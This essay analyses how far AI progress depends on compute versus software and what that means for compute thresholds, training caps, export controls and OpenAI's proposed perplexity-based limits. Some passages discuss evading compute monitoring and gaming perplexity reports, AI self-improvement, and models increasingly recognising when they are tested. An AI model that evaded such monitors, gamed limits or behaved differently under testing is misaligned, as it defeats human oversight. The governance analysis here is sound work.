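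How much this would slow progress depends on where past software gains came from. Suppose training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and software gains, measured against an old LSTM, multiply its effect by another 2.1 each year. Effective compute, the number of operations an LSTM would need to match the newest model, then grows 8.6-fold a year.

If software gains are independent of scale, researchers find a 2.1-fold improvement every year, whatever the size of the training runs. If annual compute growth then falls from 4.1-fold to 2-fold, effective compute still grows 4.2-fold (2 × 2.1). But if all the gains come from scale, they reflect one old invention whose advantage over the LSTM grows with compute C in proportion to C^0.53 (4.1^0.53 is about 2.1). Doubling compute then raises that advantage 1.44-fold, and effective compute grows about 2.9-fold (2 × 1.44).

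| Yearly growth in compute | Software gains independent of scale | 88% of gains from scale | All gains from scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 8.6× | 8.6× | 8.6× |
| 2× | 4.2× | 3.0× | 2.9× |
| None | 2.1× | 1.09× | 1× |

The middle case uses the share that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to the transformer and to rebalancing parameters and data. All three cases fit the past equally well because compute grew steadily.

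These growth rates depend on the reference model. Measured against today's transformer, scale-independent gains still add 2.1-fold a year, because new methods keep improving on today's. Scale-dependent gains add nothing, because today's transformer already includes the one invention that produced them. For the same models, effective compute therefore grows 4.1-fold a year before the slowdown and 2-fold after it, compared with 8.6-fold and 2.9-fold when measured against an LSTM.

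Forecasters overestimate gains when they combine growth measured in LSTM-equivalent compute with returns measured on a modern transformer. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a modern transformer's score, 4.1-fold annual growth adds 6.1 points a year. Applying the same 10 points to the LSTM-equivalent figure of 8.6-fold gives 9.3 points, about 50% too high, because it counts the transformer's advantage at scale twice.

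Forethought makes the same comparison with the MIT estimates for 2017 to 2025. At the compute used by leading models, the combined gain implies that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months, close to the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months. Even that slower rate comes mostly from the switch to the transformer, which happened only once. On the current MIT figures, all the other improvements together give a gain of about 2.9-fold at that scale, or one doubling every five years.

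That is too pessimistic as a forecast of all software progress, because the MIT estimates leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently rose for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests the same. But compute for experiments was still growing fast, so neither case shows what would happen if all of a company's compute stopped growing.

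### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model an AI agent's time horizon as a function of effective training compute. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experiment compute and on how much harder new ideas become to find. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithms soon improve at a fixed multiple of that rate. Therefore, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizons.

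In the example above, this model also gives about 2.9-fold growth in effective compute after the slowdown, but for a different reason. Researchers find fewer improvements because they can run fewer experiments, even if each improvement works equally well at every scale. The 4.2-fold figure therefore assumes that experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate while training compute slows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker combined the model with OpenAI's own spending projections, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and then flatten. Agents would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

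The model predicts that time horizon rises with compute at a constant rate when algorithms stay the same. In a test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, but the largest AI models gained somewhat less than the line predicted. If returns to compute do diminish, the one-week milestone would come seven years late instead of two.

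The conclusion depends on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker added human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year, to their model. Halving the growth rate of compute then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the number of researchers grew slowly. The model leaves out AI agents, whose numbers can grow much faster.

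Time horizons have also grown faster than the trend the model extrapolates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced the time horizon, starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, assumes that horizons double every seven months, and projects a horizon of one month of work 4.8 years after o1's release. By February 2026, about 14 months after that release, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. That is 4.2 doublings, compared with two at the old pace. Either compute also grew about twice as fast as before on a logarithmic scale, or time horizons do not follow compute as closely as the model assumes. Part of the jump may be a one-time gain from the spread of reasoning training.

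A later slowdown in compute could still delay progress. Greenblatt expects a lag of perhaps two to three years before slower compute growth slows AI progress, while the time-horizon model has no lag.

### The case for and against a software-driven acceleration

In a software-driven acceleration, often called a software intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software. The better software makes them more capable, or lets more copies run on the same chips, so they improve it even faster.

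Most models of this process depend mainly on one number, r, the returns to software research. If doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and the pace of research rises in proportion to efficiency, the process speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below. Each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 19% more if r is 0.8. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

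Those estimates need two corrections, one that raises r and one that lowers it. Most assume that software improves 3-fold a year. If the true rate is 10-fold, as Anson Ho now thinks, the same research produced about 2.1 times as much progress on a logarithmic scale, and r rises by the same factor. But the estimates also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs. If 88% of the gains came from scale, only 12% of the measured progress would continue at fixed compute, and an r of 1 would fall to 0.12. The corrections cancel if scale accounts for about half of all software progress. Nobody has measured that share for data and post-training together.

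The strongest reason to doubt an acceleration is that researchers have found few large gains that work at fixed compute. Ho argues that if such methods were easy to find, somebody would probably have found them. But developers expected to have far more compute every year, which gave them good reason to look for methods that do well in large runs. The small number of discoveries that work at fixed compute may partly reflect where they looked. Thousands of AI researchers could also test many small improvements, although small improvements to the transformer overlapped in the MIT experiments.

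Better data can also ease the compute bottleneck. The 12-fold gain from six years of web corpora came with training runs held at 10¹⁹ FLOP. AI systems might similarly produce better tasks for reinforcement learning. However, Forethought cites a study claiming that data filtering helps less as compute grows and that a large enough run should use no filtering at all. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning probably works much better at scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

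Scale dependence can also make an acceleration more plausible. Forethought describes improvements as pools that become available as compute rises. If so, the record at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to how much researchers would find at 10²⁷, and an acceleration that began after a large increase in compute might draw on methods that are unknown today. This argument widens the uncertainty in both directions but provides no evidence that the next pool is large.

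Company scientists are more confident. Anthropic's McCandlish said in December 2026 that progress could keep speeding up even without much larger training runs, as AI does more of the research on algorithms (IT之家). OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Both have seen private results, but neither company has published a measurement of progress at fixed compute.

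Ho estimates about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. Looking into scale dependence made him think a software-driven acceleration less likely. A moderate speed-up is much easier to defend than an explosion, because it requires only that AI labour adds something to research, while an explosion requires r to stay above 1 with compute fixed.

### Advancing the frontier and catching up with it

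A limit on compute has to address both frontier progress and the later catch-up, which takes less compute, and the two can move at different rates. Greenblatt thinks efficiency at a fixed capability is easier to improve at first but can't improve as far.

Catch-up rates determine how long a lead in compute lasts. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, it falls tenfold in 25 months. At the annual catch-up rates of 16-fold and 60-fold that MIRI estimated, a tenfold fall takes 10 and 7 months. Those rates include distillation, so they apply to a developer who can use a leader's outputs, not to the leader itself.

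Suppose a government decides that a capability is dangerous at a time when only one company has it and reproducing it takes 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute required falls 16-fold a year, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP could reproduce it after about 20 months. The policy may then need to cover many more organisations than it first did, regardless of progress at the frontier.

### Legal thresholds for training compute

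The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above a set size, but a new order revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which Anthropic described as a starting point when it supported the bill.

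A compute threshold works if models above it are usually riskier than those below it, even if compute is not the main cause of progress. The causes of progress still matter because better software weakens the link between compute and risk over time, so a fixed threshold ends up leaving out models as capable as those it once covered.

Advocates still have good reasons to base limits on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists three: large training runs need buildings and power that others can detect, governments can restrict access to chips, and operations can be counted. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect, restrict or count. A developer can also calculate before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, but can test it for dangerous capabilities only once it exists.

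The same paper notes that the thresholds in every jurisdiction it examines rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of these jurisdictions can check them independently. A developer can stay below a threshold by distilling a stronger model, fine-tuning an existing one, or splitting a run across several reporting boundaries.

Experts have also asked for the EU and California thresholds to move in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues, cited in the hardware paper, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold would miss some strong models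 and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

The two recommendations respond to different errors, since a threshold can be low enough to burden ordinary models or high enough to miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's disclosure makes the second error look more serious than before, because some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. But lowering the threshold tenfold would help for only about two years if software improves 3-fold a year, or one year if it improves 10-fold.

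McCandlish recommends keeping compute as one test and adding others, including what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research. Compute thresholds would then serve as a first filter, the use the evidence best supports.

### Caps on training runs and experiments

A cap on compute needs much stronger evidence than a reporting threshold does, because it works only if developers who cannot use more compute are unable to get the same capability some other way. A proposed international agreement that Forethought discusses would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Because the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3-fold a year, the drafters think the agreement must also ban some research on algorithms, a ban they concede is controversial.

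Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the research ban. If most past gains appeared only because training runs grew, a cap would by itself stop much of that progress. This matters most over long periods, such as the time needed to build the means of enforcing a cap. The hardware paper cites estimates that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. The next table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match a model trained at the end of that time with 10²⁴ FLOP.

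| Software progress at fixed compute | After 5.5 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, none of it from scale | 4 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| 1.57× a year, as Patel and Han measured for data and recipes | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.14× a year, with 88% of 3× progress from scale | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Only the middle row uses a direct measurement at fixed compute, but the runs had at most 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also left out post-training, so reinforcement learning could push the true figures higher. A cap set at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably need lowering every few years even if scale-dependent algorithms contributed most of the historical gain.

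A cap on the largest run also leaves experiments unrestricted, and they used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The case for extending the cap to experiments assumes that researchers cannot make do with smaller ones. Barnett found that about half of 36 published innovations would have been possible under a tight cap, which is evidence against this assumption, though his list omits failed experiments and secret methods.

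Some proposals would instead restrict algorithms while letting compute grow. Forethought describes a plan called AI 2040, in which training runs would rise from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035, or about 4.6-fold a year, while algorithmic progress slows. That slowdown would be hard to maintain because some algorithms gain a larger advantage as compute grows. On the MIT curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew in proportion to C^0.39, so a similar undiscovered method would become about 200 times as valuable over that range. Even a careless experiment might then reveal it. Forethought compares this to a badly built transformer today, which would still easily beat an LSTM.

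Any cap also depends on inspectors finding the runs that break it. An Nvidia H100 running at a third of its top speed performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 39,000 of them for that long. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,900, which are much easier to hide. The pseudonymous writer backslashN points out that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of these, a proposal called Plan A, would publish new algorithms on the assumption that monitors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, monitors would have to watch many more clusters.

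The available monitoring methods detect honest users more reliably than people trying to evade detection. Software can recognise AI training from its power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to the hardware paper, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people who disguise their training. Cloud companies' billing records show who rented chips, but they do not cover chips that a company runs in its own data centres.

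### Export controls as a way of buying time

Export controls can work only if compute affects relative capability. They can succeed even when software progress is rapid, as long as the restricted country's developers improve their software no faster than everyone else. A tenfold gain in efficiency would offset a tenfold shortage of compute. That gain takes about two years at 3-fold a year, but ten months if restricted developers can catch up at 16-fold a year. Evidence from the American controls does not show which rate applies, because studies cannot separate the controls' effect from the effects of distillation, smuggling and stockpiled chips.

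This calculation supports using controls to delay a rival, but not to deny it a capability permanently. The delay lasts longer if outsiders cannot distil the leader's models or read about its methods, so rules on chips work best alongside protection for model outputs and research. Even if rivals catch up quickly, a ten-month delay can still be valuable, depending on what the leading country does with the time, for example whether it develops safeguards before the same capability spreads.

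### Limits based on perplexity

A limit on a result, instead of on an input such as compute, would not weaken as methods improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from a single process, training a model to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large amount of text. He therefore regards perplexity as the measure to compare between companies.

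Under the proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would agree not to pass a set level of perplexity "and other measurements" until they had reached a stated milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects that by then current auditing methods will work less well and models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

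Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published a wider proposal. It would limit how far AI systems may exceed human ability and require developers to show that their safeguards work before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

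Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a metric for limits because it falls both when a developer uses more chips and when it finds a better algorithm, so nobody has to know which was responsible. In OpenAI's own figures, Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, a change that a compute threshold might not have captured. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

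But the proposal assumes that capability follows pre-training, which does not fit the record before 2026 well. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. In his reply of 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan concluded that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3 (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)).

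Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. At almost no cost, a developer could change its training so that the reported loss looked worse while the finished model was just as strong, for example by moving some useful text from pre-training into a later stage. An outside evaluator with a secret test text could catch a false report but not this kind of change, because the base model really would be worse until later training made up the difference.

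Kaplan's remaining objection is that, under such a limit, a company that could not improve pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks and rewards a model trains on, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warned in its reply that companies could use the pause to find better ways to train models, which might make the next step up larger.

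Olmo 3's scores rose with a longer reinforcement learning run and the same pre-training, so a limit on pre-training would leave room for progress. However, the chess models with the lowest pre-training loss gained most from reinforcement learning. If that holds for language models, a perplexity limit would also reduce how much developers could gain by switching to reinforcement learning, and would slow progress without stopping it. Companies would probably spend more on reinforcement learning anyway as their budgets grew.

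Davidmanheim points out that perplexity is hard to compare across companies because it is an average per token, and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.63. The second falls below Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window, although both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the choice of test text would still favour some developers.

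Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, and he published Anthropic's own curve in response. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published figures in September on the share of its research that AI performs and on how well it oversees its agents.

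These measures are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, but they still have the attribution problem. A score for overall capability depends on the choice of benchmarks and on how many tokens the model may use. The speed-up from AI is harder to establish, even from inside a company. METR's and Tadepalli's estimates of AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration differed widely, so whether a limit based on that share had been reached would have depended on which estimate the regulator accepted.
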